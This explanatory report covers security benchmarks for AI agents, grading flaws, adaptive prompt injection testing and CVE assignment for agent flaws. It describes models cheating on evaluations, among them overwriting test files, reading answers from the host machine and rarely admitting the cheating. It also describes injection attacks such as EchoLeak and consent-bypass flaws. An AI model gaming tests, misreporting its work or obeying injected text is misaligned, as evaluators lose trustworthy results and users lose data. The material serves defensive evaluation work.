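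*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared model rankings on four benchmarks using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement, and found a value close to 0. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks cover different kinds of risk, and an agent may handle one kind well and another badly. The result is still a good reason to distrust any single "safety score". The paper also lists 45 benchmarks and related tools, but its comparison table lacks the number of tasks or tools for 26 of them.

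### The rules behind 80 benchmarks

A benchmark also needs a standard for what a secure agent should do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benchmarks state that standard in a form anyone could check.

The researchers searched the preprint server arXiv for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 553 candidates. They excluded papers on robotics and reinforcement learning, which left 413. After checking that a language model's labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100, they used the model to remove papers that did not propose a benchmark. They inspected the remaining 301 themselves and kept 80 that tested the security or safety of agents with tools. They sorted these by policy, meaning the security and safety requirements each benchmark sets for the agent.

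| Policy | Benchmarks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49 (61%) | AgentHarm expects the agent to refuse to forge a passport but never tells it that safety comes first |
| Goals only | 19 (24%) | The agent must refuse "unsafe" requests, with no definition of unsafe |
| Verifiable rules | 7 (9%) | An airline agent may not cancel a booking if the customer has already flown part of it |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) | |

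A benchmark in the top row can still have precise grading. AgentHarm has detailed scoring rules, but the agent doesn't see them and has to guess what the benchmark's designers regard as common sense. Benchmarks also differ on what the agent should do. One requires it to ask the user before sharing any private information, while another leaves it to judge whether sharing is suitable in the social setting. A third, CRMArena-Pro, has two almost identical questions about a sales lead, and the agent is supposed to answer one and refuse the other as a breach of privacy.

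The missing policy matters less for a test such as AgentDojo, where the agent clearly should not send a security code to a stranger, than for one where the right behaviour depends on a company's own rules. Five of the seven benchmarks with verifiable rules apply them to the agent as a whole, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as airline bookings. General-purpose agents do too many things for anyone to list the rules in advance.

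The review covers only one preprint server, and the line between a goal and a verifiable rule is a matter of judgement. But the researchers followed citations to 61 more candidates and found no further benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent, so such benchmarks probably are rare. The researchers favour guardrails written in ordinary code. These need verifiable rules to work, which may be why the researchers treat the missing rules as such a serious fault.

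### Matching a benchmark to a deployment

The useful starting point is a list of every place where someone else's text can reach the agent. For MailClerk these are emails, shared files, the descriptions of any outside tools, and its memory. Different deployments call for different tests:

- For an office assistant that reads mail and files, AgentDojo's workspace tests are the closest match, with AgentDyn for longer tasks.
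- An agent connected to other companies' MCP servers also needs MCPTox or MSB, because a good result on tool output says little about tool descriptions.
- WASP suits agents that browse the web, and OS-Harm and RedTeamCUA suit agents that operate a whole desktop.
- A coding agent could use the terminal environment in *AgentDojo Inspect*, which tests whether an attacker can get the agent to run hostile code.
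- If the public can give the agent instructions, AgentHarm is relevant too.

A published score for the model is useful only for initial screening. The supplier should test the whole agent with the system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards that customers will get, and report results with the safeguards on and off. It can add its own tasks and attacker goals to AgentDojo, which is designed to be extended. The 20 tasks and 5 goals in the earlier example might take some days to write, but they would reveal more about MailClerk than hundreds of tests involving hotel bookings. The tests should include adaptive attacks, which testers revise to work against this particular agent.

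Before choosing a benchmark, it also helps to check that its attacks, test cases and grading scripts are public. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review covering 11 security benchmarks and test environments, cautions that published files may be incomplete or may not run, so a short trial is worthwhile.

Some requirements don't need a benchmark because ordinary code can enforce them. Hong and colleagues studied 126 requirements for an airline and retail assistant, a car's voice assistant and a medical records agent, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them, nearly all with a simple check. For example, code could block MailClerk from sending attachments to unknown addresses, regardless of what the model had read. Benchmarks would be most valuable for behaviour that such rules can't capture, such as whether a hostile email can distort MailClerk's summary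 of the morning's messages.

Some attack surfaces have few or no benchmarks to choose from. Among the 25 benchmark papers that Shahriar and colleagues examined, 14 tested tool output, 9 tested the user's request, and one, apparently ASB, tested memory. None tested messages between agents or reflection, the step in which an agent reviews its own work and feeds the result into its next decision.

Attacks on an agent's memory are hard to test with AgentDojo and similar benchmarks, which reset everything between tasks and so erase any poisoned note before the next one. MINJA, an attack that plants false records in an agent's memory through ordinary questions, therefore needed its own test. It got the records into memory 98.2% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal 76.8% of the time. Agent-in-the-Middle likewise found no existing benchmark for attacks that intercept and rewrite messages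 between agents. For now, a company that runs several cooperating agents will have to write its own tests for the messages between them.

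## Checking a benchmark result and keeping the benchmark current

A supplier that has run a suitable benchmark still has to decide whether to trust the score. The grader may have counted failures as successes, or the agent may have looked up the answers instead of working them out. In a test of resistance to attack, the attack success rate may be low only because the test used outdated attacks or too few of them.

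### Checks to make before believing a score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out an Agentic Benchmark Checklist with two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success only when the agent has completed the task. The checklist also covers the reporting of details such as statistical uncertainty and known flaws. When the researchers applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

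Some of the checks are cheap enough for a supplier or a careful buyer:

- Run an agent that does nothing. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, and the grader checked only that nothing had changed.
- Run a solution that is known to be correct. If it fails, the task is broken. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks.
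- Find out whether the agent can reach the answers or the grader. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work.
- Read the transcripts of surprising results, such as a weak agent passing a hard task.
- Ask for the conditions of the test, including the benchmark version, the safeguards, internet access, the number of attempts, and who wrote the attacks and when.

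Evaluators can run the same benchmark under different conditions without realizing it. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that CAISI staff ran a coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The staff discovered the difference only by accident, when they read the other evaluators' transcripts.

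A test of resistance also needs the opposite of the do-nothing agent, a script that carries out every planted instruction. MailClerk's supplier could write one and run it through the 100 attack cases, where its attack success rate should be 100%. If the grader records only 80%, it is missing a fifth of the successful attacks, and MailClerk's own 12% is probably too low.

### How CVE-Bench counted failed attacks as successes

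CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking ability, had faulty grading even though experts had checked every task. It contains 40 critical vulnerabilities from CVE records, all in real web applications. An agent passes by achieving one of eight outcomes, such as crashing the site or logging in as its administrator. In the first tests, agents using GPT-4o exploited about 10% of the vulnerabilities without prior knowledge of them and up to about 15% with it (Kang, 2025, *CVE-Bench*).

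One group of tasks involved time-based SQL injection. In this attack, the attacker sends a query that makes the database pause if a condition is true, so the delay reveals whether it is. The grader checked the database log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could therefore pass by putting SLEEP in a part of the query that the database never ran.

In another group of tasks, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly over the test network. The developers noticed because an agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a fairly complex task of this kind. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the repairs in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

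| Attack | What the old grader accepted | What version 2.0 requires | Tasks affected | Fall in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-based SQL injection | SLEEP anywhere in the log | Data from a particular database column | 9 | Up to 32.5 points |
| Contact with a forbidden server | Contact from any source | Contact from the web application itself | 3 | Up to 10 points |

These drops can't refer to the score on all 40 tasks, because regrading nine tasks could lower that score by at most 22.5 percentage points, and regrading three by at most 7.5. The figures presumably describe smaller groups of tasks, so subtracting 32.5 points from an old overall score would be a mistake.

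Another loophole that needed repair was that two tasks counted a failed login as a success. CAISI, which uses its own version of the benchmark, found that several models had produced the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. CAISI has since added a rule to the prompt that such attempts count as failures. Version 2.1 of CVE-Bench no longer counts a file upload as a success and instead requires the agent to run its own code on the server.

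*CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score was on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, which still had the faulty graders. The two main faults affected at most 12 tasks, so they could change a score on 34 tasks by up to about 35 percentage points. They can't explain most of the rise from 10%, but they make the size of the improvement uncertain.

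### When the agent attacks the benchmark

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that anyone testing agents in security work should treat the benchmark itself as a system under attack. Their paper, which grew out of an April 2026 workshop at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, describes three classes of problem: benchmark vulnerabilities, temporal staleness and runtime uncertainty.

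Benchmark vulnerabilities are flaws that let an agent reach the answers, change the score or leave the test environment. An agent that is good at finding security holes may find one in the benchmark more easily than in the target. In one example, an agent has to find a flaw in a program inside a container, an isolated environment on a host machine. It discovers that it can control the software that manages the containers, so it reads the answers from the host machine without ever looking at the program.

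*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests without being prompted to. The cheating rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The institute reads transcripts by hand before publishing a score and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results.

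Other researchers have told agents to look for shortcuts, which shows what a benchmark permits rather than what agents usually do. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated audit could cheat on almost every task in nine of ten agent benchmarks, mostly through benchmark-wide design flaws. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks across five benchmarks. The two rates are hard to compare because the audits used different methods and benchmarks.

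Abdelnabi and colleagues propose three defences against benchmark vulnerabilities:

- Outer protections isolate the agent with hardware and keep the answers under separate access rights, so that the test doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour.
- Canaries are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one turns up in the agent's output, its score doesn't count.
- Testers can also pay for an agent to cheat deliberately. If it can't break the benchmark with, say, $10,000 of computing, they could treat the benchmark as secure enough for tasks that cost less to solve honestly.

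*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses a form of the canary idea. It puts the solutions in a folder with a note telling agents not to explore it, so opening the folder shows that an agent cheated. But this method doesn't detect agents that cheat in other ways.

Repairs can fail in a similar way. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs and found that an agent could sometimes reach the same protected answer by a second route after a patch closed the first. To test a patch, they now replay the old exploit and then run fresh attempts. On one coding benchmark, confirmed cheating rose from 24% of passed tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed cheating. The test settings varied, but the fall is a reason not to assume that more capable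 models always cheat more.

Security benchmarks go stale as software changes, solutions appear online and new attacks emerge. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which statisticians revise as people buy different things. They suggest keeping some tasks stable for comparison over time and adding new ones from recent CVE records and hacking competitions. Agents could also write new tasks, but an agent that shares the tested agent's blind spots might write tasks that fail to expose them.

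Runtime uncertainty arises because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, find a hint in an outside database, or write a faulty testing tool and report the tool's crash as a flaw in the target. The authors recommend repeating runs and reporting the worst case as well as the average. They also recommend "introspection", in which software outside the agent's reach records the agent's code, tool calls and file access. They haven't tested these measures together, and recording everything would be demanding.

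Most of this evidence comes from coding and hacking tests, in which agents can run commands. An AgentDojo agent has only simulated tools, so it has little chance of reaching the grader. For tests like AgentDojo, outdated attacks are probably a bigger problem than cheating.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures resistance to messages written earlier, often against weaker models. Developers can train their models to resist those messages, while a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models in a public competition often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A benchmark built from attacks that beat weaker models is therefore a poor test of a more robust model.

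CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, gave an early demonstration in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of the time, in AgentDojo's office workspace. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British colleagues developed new attacks on some of the user tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the particular office.

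Published defences were just as fragile. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a language model to revise attacks against twelve defences, which raised the attacks' success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition that CAISI discussed, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and, in most cases, to leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack.

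By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models less than 1% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind then asked whether a stronger attacker would do better. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to get the agent to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action.

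The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposed a hostile text and revised it after seeing the target's response, and the teams shared notes and their best attempts. The group could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Groups built on three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A group built on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. The same group succeeded in 99 scenarios against each of three open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

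Google switched off its defences outside the model for these tests, so a customer's risk could be much lower. With those defences on, a modified version of the attacker, using a weaker model, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. An older public attack tool succeeded in 2. Even so, the results for Gemini 4 Argon show that the same model can look perfectly secure or clearly vulnerable depending on the attacker.

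An adaptive test therefore needs a description of the attacker as well as a success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. Under this protocol, the attacker would know the defence's rules, and testers would also report how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks the user for approval. For MailClerk, a defence that asked the employee to approve every email might score well until the employee began approving requests without reading them.

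### What an attack rate means over many attempts

Suppose MailClerk resists all 100 attack attempts in a test. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability of success, *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit. The limit is about 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios in which The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5. A supplier that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

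A low attack success rate can still be serious if the attacker can keep sending emails. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%.

Real attempts rarely fit this formula because the average often mixes vulnerable cases with resistant ones, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. If half of MailClerk's cases were immune and each attempt on the other half had a 10% chance of success, the average would still be 5%, but after 25 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only about 46% of cases. CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Claude Opus 4.5 results in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* follow a similar pattern.

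| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. In the Google DeepMind study, if every attempt had the same chance of success, 13% after 150 attempts would have become about 26% after 320. The observed figure was 34%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain part of the difference, but we would expect a higher figure if the swarm was learning.

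Repeating a message adds less information than trying a new one. If MailClerk's 100 attempts were ten emails sent ten times each, and each email always had the same result, the test would effectively contain ten attempts, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 3%. Repeated attempts on real models fall somewhere between identical and independent. In a small experiment, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that a small open model obeyed the most effective kind of attack about half the time. It estimated that sending one prompt ten times would succeed at least once 93.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ten independent attempts.

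This arithmetic doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. One assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, but the upper limit of 0.05% would apply only to similar attacks. Willison (2026) pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

### Keeping a benchmark current

Test material can leak into a model's training data, or the agent can look it up during the test. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three tasks in Cybench, another hacking benchmark, by finding solutions online. CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. CVE-Bench 2.0 guards against leaks into training data by generating new secret values when a test starts. In a test of resistance to attacks, leaked attacks make a model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse those particular messages.

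Hidden test sets reduce the risk. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a chatbot safety test with 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps private for official testing. Gray Swan, which ran the prompt injection competition, published its test software but withheld nearly all the successful attacks. However, it gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models. The developers could train on these attacks, so later improvement against them may not carry over to new ones.

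Every fix that can change a score also needs a new version number. AgentDojo's change log, which Safety CLI reproduces, records a new benchmark version after a fix to the travel tasks. The US government has its own version of AgentDojo and the UK government hosts another implementation, so a score labelled only "AgentDojo" may be hard to compare with another.

Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that nearly every new model passes it, it should no longer be used to rank models. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers kept using one network intrusion dataset for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. A saturated benchmark is still useful as a regression test, which checks whether an update has brought back an old weakness.

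Hosting a benchmark safely matters more as agents improve. In one misconfigured UK test, a model ran code on an outside service while trying to get into the institute's systems. Benchmark operators need to isolate the agent, monitor its connections and keep real credentials away from it.

This work takes money and staff time. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, and the prompt injection competition had a prize fund of $40,000. Adaptive tests add computing costs. Testing one model in the Google DeepMind study could take 32,000 attempts (up to 320 in each of 100 scenarios), not counting the attackers' own reasoning. Someone also has to read transcripts and revise the tasks long after the original paper is published.

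### Who runs the benchmarks

University researchers built AgentDojo and CVE-Bench and made them public so others could find faults and build on them. But a research group may have little reason or money to maintain an old benchmark. Shared infrastructure could spread the work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents one such project, led from Princeton University with contributors from other universities and companies.

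Government institutes can keep tests secret and may get access that outsiders lack. CAISI has private CVE-Bench tasks, and UK AISI can test some models with the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. But outsiders can't repeat a private test, so they have to trust the institute's methods. The institutes also improve public benchmarks, as CAISI did with AgentDojo.

A consortium can pool money and agree on rules. One consortium, MLCommons, already runs official tests on private data, but its published tests are for chatbots and cover a single prompt and reply. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a draft jailbreak benchmark, on which 35 of 39 text models received lower safety grades under attack. MLCommons published the draft's results without naming the models and said the benchmark's grader made too many errors for high-stakes decisions. A separate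 group at MLCommons is responsible for developing a standard for agents.

Companies have money and useful attack data, but they have an interest in the results. The security company Check Point and its subsidiary Lakera developed the b3 benchmark with the UK institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source “b3” Benchmark to Boost LLM Security for Agents*. A security vendor benefits if a benchmark makes agents look vulnerable to attacks its products block, and a model developer benefits if its own model looks safe. AI developers helped sponsor the prompt injection competition, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. The organisers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names from participants. They also gave the full data to the British and American institutes.

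Independent repetition is more important when the tester has a conflict of interest. Such results can still be correct, and Google DeepMind published unflattering ones for its own model. Tests that use adaptive attacks are difficult to repeat because most developers of these attacks withhold the code to prevent misuse. A sensible arrangement would be for universities to publish the tasks and graders, while a government institute or consortium holds the newest attacks and runs the official tests. The vendor could pay for a test without choosing the attacks or deciding whether to publish the score.

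## Deciding whether an agent vulnerability gets a CVE ID

In the benchmark example, MailClerk carried out the attacker's goal in 12 of 100 attack cases. Those 12 successes could lead to 12 CVE IDs, one, or none, because CVE IDs are assigned to flaws rather than to successful attacks. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), usually the supplier, determines how many to assign. Under the CVE Program's rules, last revised in August 2026, the CNA decides whether there is a vulnerability, which product contains it, which CNA's scope covers that product, and whether there is one vulnerability or several.

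### Whether there is a vulnerability

The rules define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition then adds conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It isn't clear whether this second part restates the first or widens it. The difference matters for agents because a hijacked agent often violates an unwritten policy, such as not taking orders from strangers.

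MailClerk's leak qualifies on either reading because a person with no account obtained private files. If the hidden paragraph had only made MailClerk draft replies in verse, the CNA would probably reject the report, because behaviour without a security impact should not qualify.

Suppliers often add filters that look for injected instructions, and researchers often find ways around them. Under the current rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has its own flaw. The previous version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), instead gave the example of a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. That wording would have made it easier to get a CVE ID for bypassing a filter advertised as catching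 hidden text. The new wording sets no threshold for "fundamentally ineffective". Since adaptive attacks have beaten many published defences, a researcher could argue that some filters meet the description.

CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, but not when an authorised user has made a well-documented change to the defaults. For example, MailClerk's ability to email files to anyone would probably count as a vulnerability if it were on by default. The supplier would have a reasonable case for refusing an ID if an administrator had switched it on after reading a clear warning.

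CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available, so they shouldn't refuse one because prompt injection has no complete fix. A CNA that can't decide after a serious effort should also assign an ID, so that people can at least refer to the problem.

### Which product, and whose decision

An attack on an agent may involve a model, an application, a software toolkit and several MCP servers, all from different suppliers. For example, Context7, a service that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation through MCP, let its users add custom instructions for AI tools. According to a record listed on the Common Weakness Enumeration page for prompt injection, an attacker could misuse this feature to make a connected agent send out credentials and delete files.

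The damage would occur on the victim's machine, through someone else's agent. But VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the ID in August 2026, named Context7 as the affected product. This was sensible because Context7 passed on the hostile text without cleaning it. However, fixing Context7 would not stop the same agent from obeying similar text from another server.

CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, so a vulnerability in an agent that a bank builds only for its own staff would normally not get one.

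Once the product is clear, the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to start a dispute to get a second opinion.

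A supplier may also think that the fault lies in a component it bought. A supplier that is a CNA must notify the component's supplier of the vulnerability and, if that supplier is also a CNA, let it assign the ID first. MailClerk's supplier might therefore send the report to the model's developer, but the developer could well send it back. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" from its CVE policy and directs such reports to separate safety channels.

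### Hosted services

Many agents run only on their supplier's servers. The rules forbid CNAs from refusing an ID solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. If every product in a record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must tag the record accordingly.

But a flaw in a hosted service may never be listed if the supplier quietly repairs its own server. The rules recommend disclosure and an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm or when outsiders need to act or assess their risk. They don't require disclosure, and a CNA may not assign an ID to a flaw that nobody is expected to make public.

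OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE IDs for server-side issues. The word "generally" allows exceptions, which probably keeps the policy within the CVE programme's rules, but a serious flaw in a hosted agent could meet the programme's test for disclosure and still get no ID under OpenAI's usual practice. The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. GitLab, by contrast, published a CVE record in October 2026 for an agent flaw that one of its employees had found.

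### One vulnerability or several

The main test for giving two flaws separate CVE IDs is whether the supplier can fix one without fixing the other. Suppose MailClerk emailed files to a stranger in eight of its 12 failures and made a private file public through a link in the other four. Blocking mail to unknown addresses would stop the first eight, and disabling public links would stop the other four, so the supplier should assign two IDs.

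If the supplier instead redesigned MailClerk so that the model reading strangers' mail had no access to tools, that one change might stop all 12 attacks, and a single ID would seem right. A CNA that is unsure whether two flaws can be fixed independently should assign a single ID.

The same email might also hijack nine other agents built on the same model. Products that share vulnerable code share one ID. A separate rule applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions:

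- If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own ID.
- If there is no secure way, a single ID covers them all.
- If the CNA isn't sure, it should assign separate IDs.

For agents, the answer depends on whether anyone can securely use a language model that can't reliably separate instructions from data. David C's advice to limit what a tricked model can do suggests that this is possible, at least for many jobs, in which case each of the ten agents needs its own ID. Someone who thinks that no agent can safely both read strangers' mail and send mail would assign one ID to all ten, presumably attached to the model. The rules favour separate IDs in cases of doubt, which tends to place the vulnerability in the products rather than the model.

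Partial fixes also make it unclear how many IDs to assign. If MailClerk's supplier blocks white text and an attacker then succeeds with tiny grey text, the CNA may assign a new ID or keep using the old one. Over a long series of partial fixes, two careful CNAs could assign very different numbers of IDs.

### Three real flaws and a jailbreak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, and the two companies made it public in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot place private information in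 its answer in a way that automatically sent it to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and several protections on links and images. Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers, told customers they didn't need to act, and said it knew of none who were affected.

Bypassing the filter alone might not have qualified for a CVE ID, but the loss of private data clearly could. Microsoft was the CNA whose scope covered Copilot, the affected product. Since customers had nothing to install, the best reason for an ID was the potential for significant harm. Microsoft assigned one ID, although several protections had failed. It could arguably have fixed some of them separately, but the researchers' attack needed all the gaps at once, so a single ID is easy to justify.

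The GitLab case (CVE-2024-3303) was simpler, and little about the decision was specific to AI. GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and track their work. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which is an entry in a project's task list. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy hosted by Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists three ranges of affected versions, starting with 16.0 and ending with the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The flaw exposed private data, GitLab was responsible for the product, and administrators could install a fixed version.

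CVE-2026-78379 identifies a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of ready-made tools for developers who build agents. One tool runs Python code and normally asks a person for consent first. Another runs several tools as a batch, and it could pass along a setting that turned off the consent request. A crafted prompt could therefore cause code to run on the machine hosting the agent without consent. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 and published the CVE record on 25 August 2026.

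This flaw has less to do with the model than the other two do. A consent step exists to protect the user when the model does something wrong, so it should still work after an attacker has fooled the model. MoviePilot, a program for managing films, had a similar fault: a hostile web page could get its model to mark a dangerous command as confirmed, which bypassed a safety check. In both products, the model could switch off a control on its own actions. Many agents may include Amazon's faulty tool, but they share its code, so they also share its CVE ID.

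The last case is hypothetical. A researcher downloads a model with public weights and finds a prompt that makes it explain something its developer trained it to refuse. The model is not part of an agent, and no other user's data is at risk.

A CNA would have trouble at every step. The jailbreak breaks the developer's policy, but perhaps not a *security* policy. Safety training also resembles an imperfect detection technique, and a way around such a technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rule on doubtful cases, however, favors counting it. If the developer's CNA policy resembles OpenAI's, the report is out of scope, and a Root may have to decide. It would also be difficult to decide how many vulnerabilities there are, because the same wording might work on models from five companies and fail on all of them after a small change. A jailbreak of this kind does not clearly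 belong in the CVE list. If the same wording made MailClerk release another customer's files, a vulnerability in MailClerk could still qualify.

### The working group's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program's working group on such cases began in August 2024, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, recorded that the AI Working Group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should receive IDs. Later that month, the CVE Program (2025) noted that the group also planned a series of blog posts on AI terms, case studies and ways to interpret the CNA rules.

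Progress on the document, which became a "playbook", was slow. According to CVE Program minutes from 30 April 2025, a review of the first draft was scheduled for 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. In later minutes, the CVE Board still expected a first draft by 7 July. By then, the group had also collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs for the maintainers of the weakness list and the severity scoring system.

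The CVE Board discussed the draft on 1 October 2025. The draft was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it focused on prompt injection and on bugs in loading model files, which can let a malicious file run code. The working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They hadn't chosen between a white paper and a blog post, but there was broad support for adding case studies to the CVE website.

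The CVE programme had apparently not published a final playbook by early December 2026. The rules revised that August mention AI only where they forbid CNAs to base assignment decisions on technology alone, so CNAs have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply to prompt injection.

According to Keller, the group concluded early on that a prompt injection generally should not get a CVE ID if it only evades detection, but can get one if it causes a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. Keller works for a security vendor and the account is second-hand, but this distinction is consistent with the rules and explains why EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw qualified. It would probably exclude the jailbreak.

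The view that most issues lie in applications is harder to test. If the group based this view on existing CVEs, its sample would contain few flaws in bare models, because CNAs often reject them.

### Should a model ever have a CVE?

NVIDIA goes further than the working group and argues that CVEs should hardly ever apply to models. It divides proposed model CVEs into three categories:

- Flaws in the software that loads or serves a model should receive CVEs in that software's name.
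- Tampered weights and poisoned datasets are mainly a matter for supply-chain security.
- Statistical behaviours, such as repeating training data or obeying adversarial prompts, are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition. Application developers should limit the harm.

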